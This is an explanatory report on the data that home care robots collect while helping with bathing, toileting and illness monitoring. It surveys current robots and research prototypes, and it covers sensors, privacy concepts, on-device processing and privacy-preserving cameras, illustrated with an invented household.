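# Data governance for home care robots that see bathing, toileting and illness

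## Home care robots and the people they look after

A home care robot helps an ill, disabled or older person at home. Some makers build robots for care, and others sell general household robots that end up in homes where somebody needs care. Care workers classify the help people need using a standard list, the activities of daily living. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) describes these as basic personal tasks such as bathing, dressing, using the toilet, eating, walking and getting into or out of a bed or chair. A companion list, the instrumental activities of daily living, covers tasks that take more planning, such as housework, shopping, cooking and taking medication. Intimate care means nursing during illness and help with washing, dressing, using the toilet and changing pads.

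Robots do very little intimate care so far. At the end of 2026, most home care robots give reminders, fetch things or move people between bed, chair and toilet, and few wash anyone. Much of what is known about camera problems in private homes therefore comes from robot vacuums and security cameras.

### What is in homes at the end of 2026

*A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes a robot that a University of New Hampshire (UNH) laboratory runs in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire, with funding from the US National Institute on Aging. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and has lived with a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda Marquis, also 59, looks after him from a motorised wheelchair, and the couple could not find enough home care workers. The robot, which they call Robbie, is a Stretch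 4, a slim wheeled machine with one arm. Older people in the lab's focus groups likened it to a coat hanger. It sits at a charging station for much of the day and rolls out several times to prompt Brian to eat lunch, drink water or exercise. It asks him whether he wants to exercise, and if he says yes, it plays a workout video on its screen.

*機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese article on what relatives can hand over to a robot, describes the routine in more detail. A written care plan on the wall includes exercise instructions, meal and medication reminders, an evening sequence and a short hygiene prompt, which Robbie gives only once Brian has gone into the bathroom. Brenda used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave Brian for long, and now she shops for herself. Robbie cannot lift or bathe anyone, according to a published summary of the Associated Press' *Caregiver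 robot helps New Hampshire couple age at home*. 林 also points out that this is one couple working with a research team, with no comparison group, so nobody can say how much time the robot would save another family.

Even a robot that never washes Brian needs some way to detect that he has entered the bathroom. UNH says its dementia care robot uses cameras, motion detection and door sensors, and checks that the person follows the prompt, which requires observing them.

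Few other households could copy the arrangement. The maker, Hello Robot, sells Stretch 4 to researchers and developers for $29,950. According to the company's *Stretch Assist*, it does not yet sell the robot for individual use. It invites a small number of people into home pilots, where its engineers and an occupational therapist bring the robot and work out with the user what it should do. The pilot users have severe mobility impairments and steer the robot themselves from a phone app. Hello Robot reports that they have managed tasks such as fetching a drink, closing the blinds and feeding themselves. Because they steer the robot, they know when it is on and what it is doing, whereas Brian, in Durham, answers a machine that other people have set up.

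Toileting machines come closer to intimate care, and they are reaching care homes before private homes. 韩 (2026), in *智能机器人进入如厕照护现场 杭州养老机构试水“有尊严的照护”*, reports on a "smart toileting robot" from Yueban, a brand of the Chinese electronics company Topband. The robot went on sale on 24 November 2026. A Hangzhou care operator called Nuanxinwo is trying it at a shared site and has signed an intention to buy. One user, a woman in her nineties, had been using it for only a few days. Her daughter used to support her on the walk to the toilet at night, and now only helps her to stand up and sit down on the machine. Citing its own figures from trials in several care homes, Topband claims that the robot saves nearly 138 minutes of care work a day for a person who needs help with every toilet visit, and reduces the overall burden of care by 10 to 20 per cent. 韩 covers labour, falls and dignity, but does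 not mention what data the machine collects.

Taiwan has gone further towards putting such equipment in private homes. Since July 2026, its long-term care scheme has rented out "smart" assistive devices after an individual assessment. 林 writes that the first 17 approved products include aids for mobility, bathing, toileting and safety monitoring.

Companion devices are the more familiar kind. They cannot touch anyone, but their microphones may well pick up a great deal. For many older adults, the closest thing to a care robot, apart from a robot vacuum, is a speaker with a voice assistant such as Alexa. Other companion devices include ElliQ, a tabletop machine that swivels and talks, and Hyodol, a South Korean companion robot. A 2026 interview-based study of Hyodol users, summarised by 林, found that older people living alone drew emotional support from treating it as a person, and that some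 came to depend on it too heavily.

Most of the humanoid robots in the news are not used in home care. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports a guess by the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. He estimates that only a few thousand of them do any work and that most of the rest were bought for entertainment. Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027, and Elon Musk gave its hands, durability and AI as the reasons (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The trouble with hands makes it less likely that a humanoid will soon be able to wash a person.

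NEO, made by the Californian company 1X, is the humanoid robot closest to home use, but accounts of its status conflict. Segal (2025), in the company profile *1X*, states that 1X has begun initial consumer deployments. The profile dates from September 2025, a month before 1X opened preorders, and the phrase probably refers to the units that Segal describes elsewhere in it as being with staff and early test users. In April 2026, 1X said in *NEO Factory* (2026) that it had booked 10,000 robots in five days, that the first would ship during 2026 and that some buyers would wait longer. Robots then coming off the line were going first to its own employees for testing at home. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. No customer delivery had been publicly reported by early December, so the safest conclusion is that NEO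 is in the homes of 1X staff and testers, and perhaps no others.

1X's NEO is not yet a care robot. According to The Robot Report, 1X promises that from the first day it will open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night, with a remote operator from the company guiding it through chores it has not learned. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reports that 1X had not specified which functions will run without that help, and puts the price at $20,000 or more, or about $500 a month to rent.

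Some older people nonetheless want technology to help them in the bathroom. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 104 people aged 65 and over by researchers at Kyung Hee University in Seoul. Asked what they wanted from robots and similar technology, 32.7 per cent chose safety checks while they use the bathroom or bathe, and 30.8 per cent chose help with getting to the bathroom at night. Asked what worried them, 31.7 per cent said robots touching their body. The sample is small, but it is believable that people are afraid of falling in the bathroom and also uneasy about a machine handling them there. Researchers are working on robots that can handle people. Tamon Miyake of Waseda University in Tokyo, for example, has presented humanoids that change a person's posture and help with dressing.

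### Why intimate care is unlike other home data

A household can limit what a robot vacuum's camera sees with crude measures, such as running the machine when everyone is out, shutting the bathroom door, or taping over the lens and accepting worse navigation. These measures don't work for a robot that washes someone, because it has to track continuously where the person's arm is, whether she is slipping and which skin it has already cleaned. If the sensing stops, the robot either stops washing or continues without sensing, which is worse.

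Privacy features for household humanoids are hard to combine with intimate care. The Robot Report says NEO will have "no go" zones and will be able to blur the faces of the people it meets. If the bathroom is a no-go zone, the robot can't see a person there, but it can't help her there either. Blurring her face leaves the rest of her body visible, and everybody in the home knows who she is anyway.

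A robot that helps with bathing or toileting needs some sensor to follow the body while it works, but it does not need ordinary video, stored data or anyone watching. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends blurred or abstracted views wherever high detail is unnecessary, and storing summaries instead of raw data. The hard cases will be those where a maker says high detail is necessary, because the maker knows far more about the machine than the family does.

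The position of the person receiving care matters as much as the robot's sensors. She is undressed, depends on the help, and often cannot get up and leave. People in that position are usually protected by being able to refuse observation and still receive care. When Stegner and Mutlu studied care workers in a senior living facility, they asked each resident for permission to follow the workers into the room. If a resident refused, the researcher waited outside while the care went ahead. To protect residents' privacy, the pair took only written notes during these visits. A robot that is both the helper and the observer cannot wait outside, so a person who refuses to be observed must also refuse the wash.

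Private homes also lack some of the outside checks that care homes have. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that care homes have staff on site, clinical governance and audits, while private homes rely mainly on consumer protection, tenancy or ownership arrangements and general privacy and safety law, often with long gaps between carers' visits. They also note that older adults are usually meant to benefit from these systems but do not always operate them. The settings that decide what a robot records may therefore be on the phone of someone who is not in the room.

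### The words for data and who holds it

In data protection law, personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person, even if it does not include a name or a face. For example, the log entry "toilet, 03:10, assisted" is personal data about the one person in the household who needs that assistance.

In European law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Suppose a care agency supplies robots to its clients and logs every toilet visit so that it can plan staffing. The agency is the controller for that log, and a cloud company that stores it on the agency's instructions is a processor. The robot's maker is also a processor if it only runs the software as the agency directs, but it is a controller for any recordings it keeps to improve its next model, because it decided why to use them. The roles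 differ elsewhere, but under any law it is useful to ask who decides why and how to use the data.

A retention period is how long an organisation keeps data before deleting it. One wash can produce data with several retention periods: camera frames that the robot discards within a second, an error report that the maker keeps for a year, and a care record that the agency must keep for longer.

### Three kinds of privacy

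Informational privacy is control over who learns facts about you. If a robot notices a rash on someone's back, most people would be content for the visiting nurse to know but would not choose to tell an insurer.

Contextual privacy concerns the norms of a place. In a bedroom or bathroom, people accept being seen by a spouse or by the person washing them, on an understanding about who looks, why and for how long. A technician who opens a still image from that bathroom may break that understanding even without learning anything new about the person in it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this idea contextual integrity, meaning that information should move only in ways that fit the setting it came from.

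Decisional privacy is the freedom to make one's own choices about one's body and private life. In care, this means being able to refuse help or stop it halfway through. It can be violated even when the other two kinds of privacy are fully protected. A robot could keep every image on board, delete it within a second, and still go on washing a woman who is trying to push it away. Robbie's yes-or-no question is a simple way to respect decisional privacy. Doing so gets harder when the same system also checks whether the person complied, because somebody then has to decide whether the robot should respond to a no with silence, another prompt ten minutes later, or a message to a relative.

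### An invented household

The following household and its robot are invented. Ruth is 84 and has moderate dementia. She needs someone to wash her and help her use the toilet. Her daughter Anna has legal authority to make the decisions Ruth lacks the capacity to make herself. A paid aide comes every morning. Ruth's robot is more capable than the machines described above. It can steady her on the way to the toilet, clean her afterwards and wash her at the basin, and it reminds her to drink.

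All three women appear in the robot's data. Anna wants to know whether her mother, Ruth, got up in the night. The aide, who is there to work, becomes a bystander (someone the robot records who is not its user) whenever she and the robot are in the bathroom together. Ruth mostly wants to be warm and to get the wash over with. Some mornings she holds out her arm for the flannel, and on others she wants nobody near her.

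## What a robot senses during washing, toileting and illness

Suppose Ruth wakes with a fever, and her robot washes her in bed instead of at the basin. University teams have built machines that do parts of this job. Their papers list the sensors, so we can trace what each one has to detect during the wash.

### One bed bath

*RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cornell University robot arm that soaps, rinses and dries a person's forearm. A camera above the bed records colour and the distance to each point in view. Software uses this to estimate where the person's joints are in three dimensions, so that the arm can place the sponge. The software does this once, at the start, which is good enough for a volunteer lying still.

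Ruth will move while she is being washed. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians at Carnegie Mellon University washed six volunteers aged 22 to 31 with wet wipes while 20 cameras tracked markers on the volunteers' bodies and the clinicians' gloves. The volunteers moved a great deal, partly because the washing pushed them about. The researchers conclude that a robot must keep re-estimating the body's pose and shape, and that no existing method does this fast enough for live contact. If this problem is solved, the robot will probably have to watch Ruth for the whole wash, whereas RABBIT needed only one look.

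The robot has to tell soapy, wet and dry skin apart, because leftover soap and water can irritate the skin. Soap is fairly easy to see, but a thin film of water barely shows in an ordinary photograph. RABBIT therefore also has a thermal camera, in which room-temperature water looks cold against warm skin. The Cornell team compared the regions that the software marked with regions that people had marked by hand, and calculated a score by dividing the area that both marked by the area that either marked. Colour images alone scored 75 per cent for water. Adding thermal images raised that to at most 79 per cent, and training the best model first on coarse thermal images and then on sharper ones raised it to 89 per cent. The training images came partly from people and partly from a nursing mannequin's arm, which the team painted in six skin tones and warmed to body temperature.

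A camera that finds water by its temperature also records, at least roughly, the temperature of nearby skin. So Ruth's fever may well show up in her bathing images, even if nobody designed the robot to check for fevers.

Once the sponge touches the person, the robot's arm blocks much of its view, so it has to work by touch. RABBIT has touch sensors in its gripper and holds a sponge mounted on springs. *SkinGrip* (Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot with two soft fingers, covered by a washcloth, that curl around an arm or leg. Electrodes in the fingers measure capacitance, an electrical quantity that rises as skin gets closer. The robot reads them ten times a second and tightens or loosens its grip accordingly. In 96 trials with 12 participants, SkinGrip's average cleaning effectiveness was 88.8 per cent on arms and 81.4 per cent on legs. It ran on an earlier model of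 the Stretch robot.

The Carnegie Mellon team also tested a robot arm without touch sensing by having it copy a clinician's back-washing strokes on a mannequin at a twentieth of the original speed. The arm pressed much harder than the clinician had, and the mannequin shook. When the team put a pressure-sensing glove on the robot's hand, the total pressure followed the clinician's reasonably well, although its spread across the hand did not. In one kind of failure, the fingers curled under and the arm kept pushing towards a pressure it could no longer reach, so the team added a time limit. They do not consider the system ready to use on people.

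How much force is too much depends on the person. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a system that uses both touch sensors along the robot's arm and spoken complaints. If someone says "my stomach hurts a bit", software identifies the body part and the requested change, here slightly less force on the abdomen. The arm then backs away, the system tests new settings on a simulated copy of the person, and the arm starts again. Seven of eight volunteers preferred this to a version that adjusted only when the force went over a limit. None of the eight had visible mobility limitations, and the method depends on people being able to describe their discomfort.

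PrioriTouch also needs a limit to start from, before anybody has complained. For each part of the body, the starting limit is

f_max = 0.7 × f_pain × S

where f_pain is a published pain limit for that part. S comes from a survey of 98 people aged 32 to 77, many of them with disabilities or limited mobility, who marked where they would accept a robot's touch. It is the number of people who chose that part divided by the number who chose the most popular part. If half as many people accept touch on a region as on the favourite one, the robot may press with at most 35 per cent of the pain limit there. Respondents rarely chose the buttocks or genitals, so S is close to zero for exactly the skin that most needs cleaning after an accident. A robot could only get past that by learning how much pressure Ruth herself tolerates in those places, and keeping a record of it.

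Refusal is harder to sense than pain. The I-Support bathing robot used microphones and depth cameras to recognise spoken commands and gestures. *Multimodal Signal Processing and Learning Aspects of Human-Robot Interaction* (Zlatintsi, Rodomagoulakis et al., 2017) reports accuracy of up to 84 per cent when older people tried the robot. Even at its best, the robot got about one command in six wrong, which is a high error rate for a command like "stop". Ruth may give no command and just push the flannel away. A pressure sensor would register the push, but somebody trying to sit up could produce the same reading.

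None of this evidence covers the most private parts of the body. RABBIT washed forearms, and SkinGrip washed arms and legs. The Carnegie Mellon recordings cover more, including the back, neck and thighs, but leave out the chest and pelvis because of ethics board restrictions, which were sensible for a study of young volunteers. As a result, nobody can use those recordings to train a robot to wash Ruth's chest or pelvis, and whoever wants to train one will probably have to record other people having those areas washed.

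### Getting to the toilet and changing pads

A person who cannot walk to the toilet needs lifting. In November 2026, *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues) showed AIREC, a wheeled humanoid at Waseda University, moving a medical mannequin from a hospital bed to a wheelchair without human help. The mannequin was 155 cm tall but weighed only 15 kg. The team had also loosely fixed its wrists and knees to make it easier to control, according to APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). AIREC replayed a movement worked out in simulation and did not adjust to the mannequin while moving it. The same movement succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

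In the simulation, the control software had the exact positions of the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. In a real bedroom, a robot would have to get these from its cameras, with its own arms and the bedclothes in the way. Miller and colleagues therefore consider touch sensing over the robot's whole body essential for noticing when someone slips and for continuing to work when the cameras can't see the person. AIREC also needs stronger motors. Holding a 50 kg person half a metre away takes about 375 newton metres of torque at each shoulder, and AIREC's motors are rated for 220.

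The paper's simulation applied random forces to the simulated person's chest during training to imitate spasms and tremors, and the software learned to hold the person more tightly. That is a good response to a spasm but would be a bad one if Ruth were struggling to get free, and force readings alone may not be enough to tell the two apart.

Researchers have also tried simpler equipment for transfers. *CART-MPC* adds sensors and motors to a hoist sling and a powered wheelchair. This system needs to register the position of the sling and the chair more than the details of the person's body.

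Pad changing is further off. A reporter in Tokyo watched AIREC roll a man onto his side with one hand on his knee and another on his shoulder, as is done before a pad change, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly* (2025). Shigeki Sugano, who leads the work, did not expect AIREC to be ready for care facilities until around 2030. Misa Matsumura, a researcher on the same government-funded programme, told NVIDIA, which supplies its computing hardware, that the team was working on changing pads and helping with baths. APPSO also describes two humanoid series from the Shenzhen company Zuowei, Tianshu and Tianji, as able to help with toileting and bathing, but this is a product description with no trial results.

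The closest published experiment to the cleaning itself used Dry-AIREC, a related robot with two cameras in its head and a torque sensor in every arm joint. *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (Idei, Miyake and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 18 recordings of a person remotely controlling the robot as it raised an 8 kg mannequin to a sitting position and wiped it with a towel. It tested the model on six more recordings, in simulation only. Data on the arm joints' angles and torques made the model's predictions more accurate when the images were poor. The model could also fill in the outline of the mannequin's body where the robot's arms hid it. With a real patient, similar software could produce an image of a part of the patient's body that the camera never saw.

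Other devices indicate when a person needs the toilet or a clean pad. DFree, a Japanese wearable, uses ultrasound on the lower abdomen to estimate how full the bladder is. Some incontinence pads carry a moisture sensor, and some bed mats detect the smell of urine or faeces. Without such sensors, a robot has to ask, check on a timetable or look inside the pad. With them, it needs to look inside Ruth's pad less often, but they produce a log of when she was wet and for how long.

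Toilets can collect much more than that. In 2020 a Stanford University team led by Sanjiv Gambhir described a device in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that fits onto an ordinary toilet. It films the urine stream to calculate flow and volume, reads the colours on a urine test strip, and sorts images of stools by shape and consistency about as well as trained medical staff. Because households share toilets, the device also has to identify the user. It does so with a fingerprint and a camera image of the skin around the anus, whose pattern differs between people. Companies have since sold simpler versions. Kohler's Dekoda, which went on sale in the United States in 2025, clips onto the rim and points optical sensors into the bowl to track hydration and gut health and to look for blood. It also has a fingerprint reader.

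### Watching over someone who is ill

Monitoring illness requires sensors that run all the time, since nobody knows when a fever will rise or a person will fall. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 48 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Fifteen used wearable devices, 18 used sensors in the room, and 15 used both.

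Wearables measure the body more directly. A wristband can track pulse and movement, and electrodes in a sock can pick up changes in the skin's conductance that go with stress, but people with dementia often forget these devices or take them off. Sensors in the room don't need Ruth's cooperation, which is both their main practical advantage and the main worry about them. Radar can pick up breathing and heartbeat through clothing and in the dark, even when the person moves slightly. An ordinary camera can estimate heart rate from tiny changes in skin colour. Sensors under the mattress are already in everyday use. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that Zenkoukai, a Japanese care operator, uses them so that staff need to make fewer rounds at night.

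Falls are the most obvious thing to watch for, and detectors often perform better in laboratory tests than at home. Volunteers in these tests usually fall on purpose, onto something soft. In 2012 Fabio Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published methods for detecting falls from a worn motion sensor on recordings of 29 real falls. On average the methods caught 57 per cent of the falls, and the best caught 83 per cent. Newer methods may well do better, but results from staged falls are weak evidence that a detector would notice someone slipping slowly down the side of a wardrobe.

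Coughs raise a similar problem. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams reported that software could recognise an infection from a recorded cough. Harry Coppock and colleagues tested this on recordings from 67,842 people in Britain and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.85. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people with similar symptoms, the score fell to 0.62. The software had mostly detected that people were ill, which they could have reported themselves. Ruth may not be able to report that she is ill, so a microphone that only counts her coughs through the night could still be useful. But it has to stay on to do that, so it will also pick up whatever she and Anna say to each other.

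### What routine records give away

The robot's task log is enough to reveal much of this information, without pictures or a sensor designed to detect illness. If the robot cleaned Ruth after two accidents a week in March and six a week in May, the log shows that her continence is getting worse. If it helped her to the toilet five times last night instead of once, she may have a urinary tract infection, which can make someone with dementia suddenly more confused. She may not be able to describe the infection herself.

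In a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Alexander Capstick and colleagues tried to detect these infections automatically, using inexpensive home sensors that track activity, sleep and night-time pulse and breathing. They had almost 28,000 days of data from 117 people with dementia. The study is one of the more realistic in the field because its participants were the intended users and lived at home. In people who were not in its training data, the software detected 65.3 per cent of infections and correctly cleared 70.9 per cent of cases without one. Suppose those rates held day by day and Ruth had an infection on five days out of 100. The software would flag about three of those five days and about 28 of the 95 healthy ones, so only about one alert in ten would be right. An alert might still be worth a phone call to a nurse, but it would be a poor basis for anything more drastic, or for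 an entry in her record that says "recurrent infections".

Speech can point to cognitive decline. In ADReSS, a 2020 research competition, teams used people's spoken descriptions of a picture to distinguish those with Alzheimer's disease from those without it. The organisers' own method classified 75 per cent of the test group correctly from the words people used, and the best entry classified about 90 per cent correctly. The test group had only 48 people, half of them with the disease, and everyone described the same picture. A robot in Ruth's bathroom would hear half-sentences over running water, but it would hear them every day for years, and a change in one person over time may be easier to detect than a difference between strangers.

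Walking and sleep work in much the same way. Kadem and colleagues describe motion sensors that detect slight abnormalities in gait, which may point to cognitive change, and networks of motion detectors and door switches that learn a household's routine and detect departures from it. A robot that steadies Ruth on the way to the toilet measures her speed and how heavily she leans on it as part of the job, and both help indicate her risk of falling. Accuracy varies a lot with the hardware. One study in the review found that, for older adults who walk slowly, step counts from the ankle were substantially more accurate than counts from the wrist, so a cheap wristband could easily make Ruth look less active than she is.

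Inferences like these will often be wrong about a particular person on a particular day, but they get stronger when combined. A warm forearm on the thermal camera is weak evidence of infection, but together with five toilet visits and an unsteady walk it makes infection a reasonable guess. A company could make that guess without keeping any images. Whether the law treats the guess as health data depends on the country.

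The sensors record other people too. The aide's hands appear in the bathing images, and the microphone picks up her voice. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a planned study that will collect audio and video of care providers as they teach a robot assistive tasks in a home setting over several visits. The researchers intend to release the data publicly. OpenRoboCare, an existing dataset of occupational therapists demonstrating care, also records where the therapists look, according to *RFM-HRI* (2026). The people in these projects are research participants, whereas Ruth's aide is only doing her job. The same kinds of sensor could show how long she takes over each wash and how gently she does it.

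| Task | Sensors | What they record | What someone could infer | Who else they capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the body for a wash | Colour and depth camera | The undressed body, its shape and posture | Weight loss, bruises, weakness on one side | The aide or a relative at the bedside |
| Telling soapy, wet and dry skin apart | Colour and thermal cameras | Close-up images of skin and its temperature | Rashes, pressure sores, possible fever | A helper's hands and arms |
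| Controlling pressure | Touch, force and capacitive sensors | Force and contact on each part of the body | Tender places, tremor, stiffness | A helper holding the same limb |
| Noticing pain or refusal | Microphone, depth camera, touch sensors | Words, gestures, pushes | Pain, distress, confusion | Anyone speaking in the room |
| Lifting, and turning for a pad change | Cameras, joint torque and touch sensors | Posture and the load on the robot's arms | Body weight, how much the person can still do | A helper on the other side of the bed |
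| Timing toilet visits and pad changes | Ultrasound, moisture and smell sensors | Bladder fullness, time of each accident | Worsening incontinence, possible infection | A bed partner, if the sensor is in the mattress |
| Analysing waste | Camera in the bowl, test strips, fingerprint reader | Images, urine flow and chemistry, identity | Dehydration, bleeding, infection | Anyone else who uses the toilet |
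| Checking vital signs and sleep | Radar, mattress sensors, wearables | Breathing, pulse, movement in bed | Acute illness, agitation, poor sleep | A bed partner |
| Detecting falls and night movement | Motion, door and floor sensors, lidar (laser distance sensing) | Position, walking speed, times out of bed | Falls risk, cognitive change | Everyone in the home |
| Listening for coughs and calls for help | Microphone | Coughs, speech, background sound | Chest illness, cognitive decline | Visitors, and callers on speakerphone |

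## Processing data on the robot instead of sending it away

Ruth's robot could, in principle, wash her without sending any images out of the house. It would analyse the camera feed on its own computer, keep the few numbers it needs and delete the pictures. The great advantage of this on-device processing is that nobody can leak or demand a picture that no longer exists. How much it protects her depends on what the robot keeps and what it sends out for other reasons.

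### From a camera frame to a few numbers

The robot's computer holds each frame from the camera above the basin in its working memory, which empties when the power goes off. A neural network estimates where Ruth's shoulders, elbows and other joints are, and the control software uses those positions to move the flannel. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and the robot can overwrite the old one as soon as the network has finished with it. That leaves a list of joint positions, which can be reduced further to a line such as "fall detected, 07:42".

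The robot does not need to keep a camera frame for long. Google DeepMind's first robot model for on-device use took 250 milliseconds to get from perception to action, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*. The camera takes seven or eight frames in that time. Software that tracks a person's arm while the robot's own arm hides it will need a longer history, perhaps several seconds, but that can stay in working memory too.

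Even if a server deletes the robot's camera frames after analysing them, the raw images have already crossed the internet and been held on someone else's computer. *To image, or not to image* (2022), a paper on cameras that filter a scene optically, calls this exposure an intrinsic risk of privacy software that runs only after a camera has recorded and transmitted the data.

Safety is another reason to keep the analysis on board. A robot holding Ruth upright must not let go or freeze if the broadband drops. Google DeepMind (2025) gave delays and unreliable connections as the reasons for using the on-device model.

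### The size of a 20-minute bath

Suppose the camera records colour video at 1280 × 720 pixels, with three bytes for each pixel, for 20 minutes:

1280 × 720 × 3 bytes × 30 frames × 1,200 seconds ≈ 99.5 GB

Hardly anyone would store video like that. Compressed to 5 megabits a second, the same bath takes up 750 MB, which many home connections could upload while the wash is still going on. Now suppose the robot keeps only 17 points on the body. A common set consists of the nose, eyes and ears, plus the shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. Each point needs three coordinates of four bytes:

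17 × 3 × 4 bytes × 30 frames × 1,200 seconds ≈ 7.3 MB

| What the robot keeps | Size | What someone could still see |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video | 99.5 GB | Everything in view |
| Compressed video | 750 MB | Nearly everything, including her face and skin |
| A 30-second compressed clip | 19 MB | The same, for one moment of the bath |
| 17 body points | 7.3 MB | How she moved, and for how long |
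| One line in a log | About 100 bytes | That she had a bath, and when |

The 7.3 MB of data doesn't show Ruth's face, skin or nakedness, which is a real gain. But anyone who plots the points gets a moving stick figure of her. It shows her height and proportions, and it shows that she lifts her left arm less than her right and that she raised both hands in front of her chest when the robot came near. Thirty samples a second can in theory capture shaking of up to 15 cycles a second, and the resting tremor of Parkinson's disease is usually four to six, although errors in the estimated positions may well hide a small tremor. If the aide is in view, the robot can produce a stick figure of her too.

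Movement can also identify people. In 2018 Mingmin Zhao and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 100 people walking and reduced each to a stick figure. Software trained on these figures named the right person more than 83 per cent of the time from two seconds of movement. This matters if a robot maker pools stick figures from thousands of homes and calls them anonymous.

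Deleting the pictures also has a disadvantage for Ruth. If she comes out of the wash with a bruise, nobody can check them to see what happened. The robot's touch sensors could partly make up for this, since a record of how hard it pressed, and where, would show whether the robot caused the bruise. That record would reveal much less about what the aide did.

### Sensors that never take an ordinary picture

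A robot that reduces video to a stick figure still has a working video camera, so a software change could make it save the video. With a different type of sensor in place of the camera, the hardware limits what the robot can record.

People seem to like the idea. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet. . . but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, asked 15 American households to help design a household robot that respected their privacy. The resulting recommendations include motion sensors and other low-detail sensors for routine work, physical covers, an option to store data only at home, and cameras that switch on only after a spoken wake word, which Ruth might not remember. The 36 participants were 32 years old on average, and the oldest was 67. They met a remotely controlled robot in a laboratory made to look like a living room.

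A depth camera records how far away each point is. It captures the shape of the body but not skin colour or printed text, although at close range the shape of a face may be enough to recognise someone. A low-resolution thermal camera shows a person as a warm blob, while a high-resolution one shows the body in some detail. Radar does not produce an ordinary picture.

These sensors can locate the body nearly as accurately as ordinary cameras. Zhao's team at MIT estimated people's poses from low-power radio waves that bounced off them. On a standard 100-point score for locating joints, the radio system scored 62.4 and OpenPose, a widely used program that works from ordinary video, scored 68.8. With a wall in the way, the radio system still scored 58.1, while the camera could see nothing. This is useful when someone is behind a shower curtain, but it also means the sensors could track neighbours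 through a wall.

Shuangjun Liu and colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston recorded 109 volunteers in bed, with and without covers, using colour, thermal and depth cameras and a pressure mat. With data from a single kind of sensor, software located up to 95 per cent of joints to within about half a head's length. That is accurate enough to tell whether someone has turned over during the night, but not to guide a flannel round a sore.

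The evidence on falls is weaker. Erik Stone and Marjorie Skubic tested a depth camera in the apartments of 13 older adults' households and gathered about nine years of recordings. The recordings contained 454 falls, but stunt actors performed 445 of them. Nine real falls are too few to show whether a depth camera misses more falls than a colour camera would.

Besides finding the body, a bathing robot has to tell soapy, wet and dry skin apart. Cornell's bathing robot RABBIT showed that this requires sensing colour and heat. Radar can't reveal whether somebody is clean. A sensible design for Ruth might use radar at night and switch on a camera only during a wash.

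#### Cameras that scramble the image

Some researchers want robots to keep their cameras but distort the images before they become digital. The University of Sydney's *New privacy-preserving robotic cameras obscure images beyond human recognition* (2024) describes a design, made with Queensland University of Technology, that moves part of the image processing into the camera's optics and analogue electronics. The distorted image is a kind of fingerprint of the scene that a robot can still use for a narrow task. A hacker who broke into the robot's computer would find only the distorted version. The researchers tried and failed to reconstruct a recognisable image, and invited others to try. They had not yet built a physical camera.

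The idea is older than the Sydney work. *Key-Nets* (2020) proposed optics that act as a secret key, so that only a neural network made for that key can interpret the measurements. The design was tested in simulation. *Privacy-Preserving Image Acquisition Using Trainable Optical Kernel* (2021) trained the optics together with the network to keep the features needed for detection and suppress the sensitive ones. Detection stayed accurate, but the method did not yet handle colour.

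*Privacy-Enhancing Optical Embeddings for Lensless Classification* (2022) describes a weakness of fixed scramblers. An attacker who can show the camera chosen scenes and see its output can work out the mask, then unscramble other people's images. If a maker fitted the same optics to every robot, the attacker would need to buy only one. The paper proposes a mask that can change, which helps against this attack but gives up some of the certainty of fixed hardware, because privacy again depends on who controls the mask's settings.

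Scrambling also limits the camera to the tasks its designers chose. *Key-Nets* presents this as an advantage, since nobody can secretly use the sensor for something else. But a robot for intimate care has many tasks, and a camera that finds arms well might miss a pressure sore that a nurse would want to know about.

The University of Michigan's *You're just a stick figure to this camera* describes a monitoring camera that replaces patients with stick figures. A sliding scale lets patients choose how much of the face and body to hide. An initial survey of 15 people suggested that some would accept a blurred face in the kitchen but want the whole body removed elsewhere.

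#### Rebuilding a person from what is left

Software can sometimes turn reduced data back into pictures. In 2019 Francesco Pittaluga and colleagues used a neural network to produce recognisable images of rooms from the three-dimensional point maps that robots and headsets use to find their way around. The network used the points and the short numerical descriptions stored with them.

Programs can also reconstruct bodies in a similar way, within limits. They can fit a standard three-dimensional body to a set of joint positions, and an image generator can then add skin and a face. The posture would be Ruth's, but the generator would invent the skin, because joint positions contain no information about it. A nude image made this way could still humiliate her. Depth data keeps more of her actual shape, so a reconstruction from it would be more accurate and therefore more intrusive.

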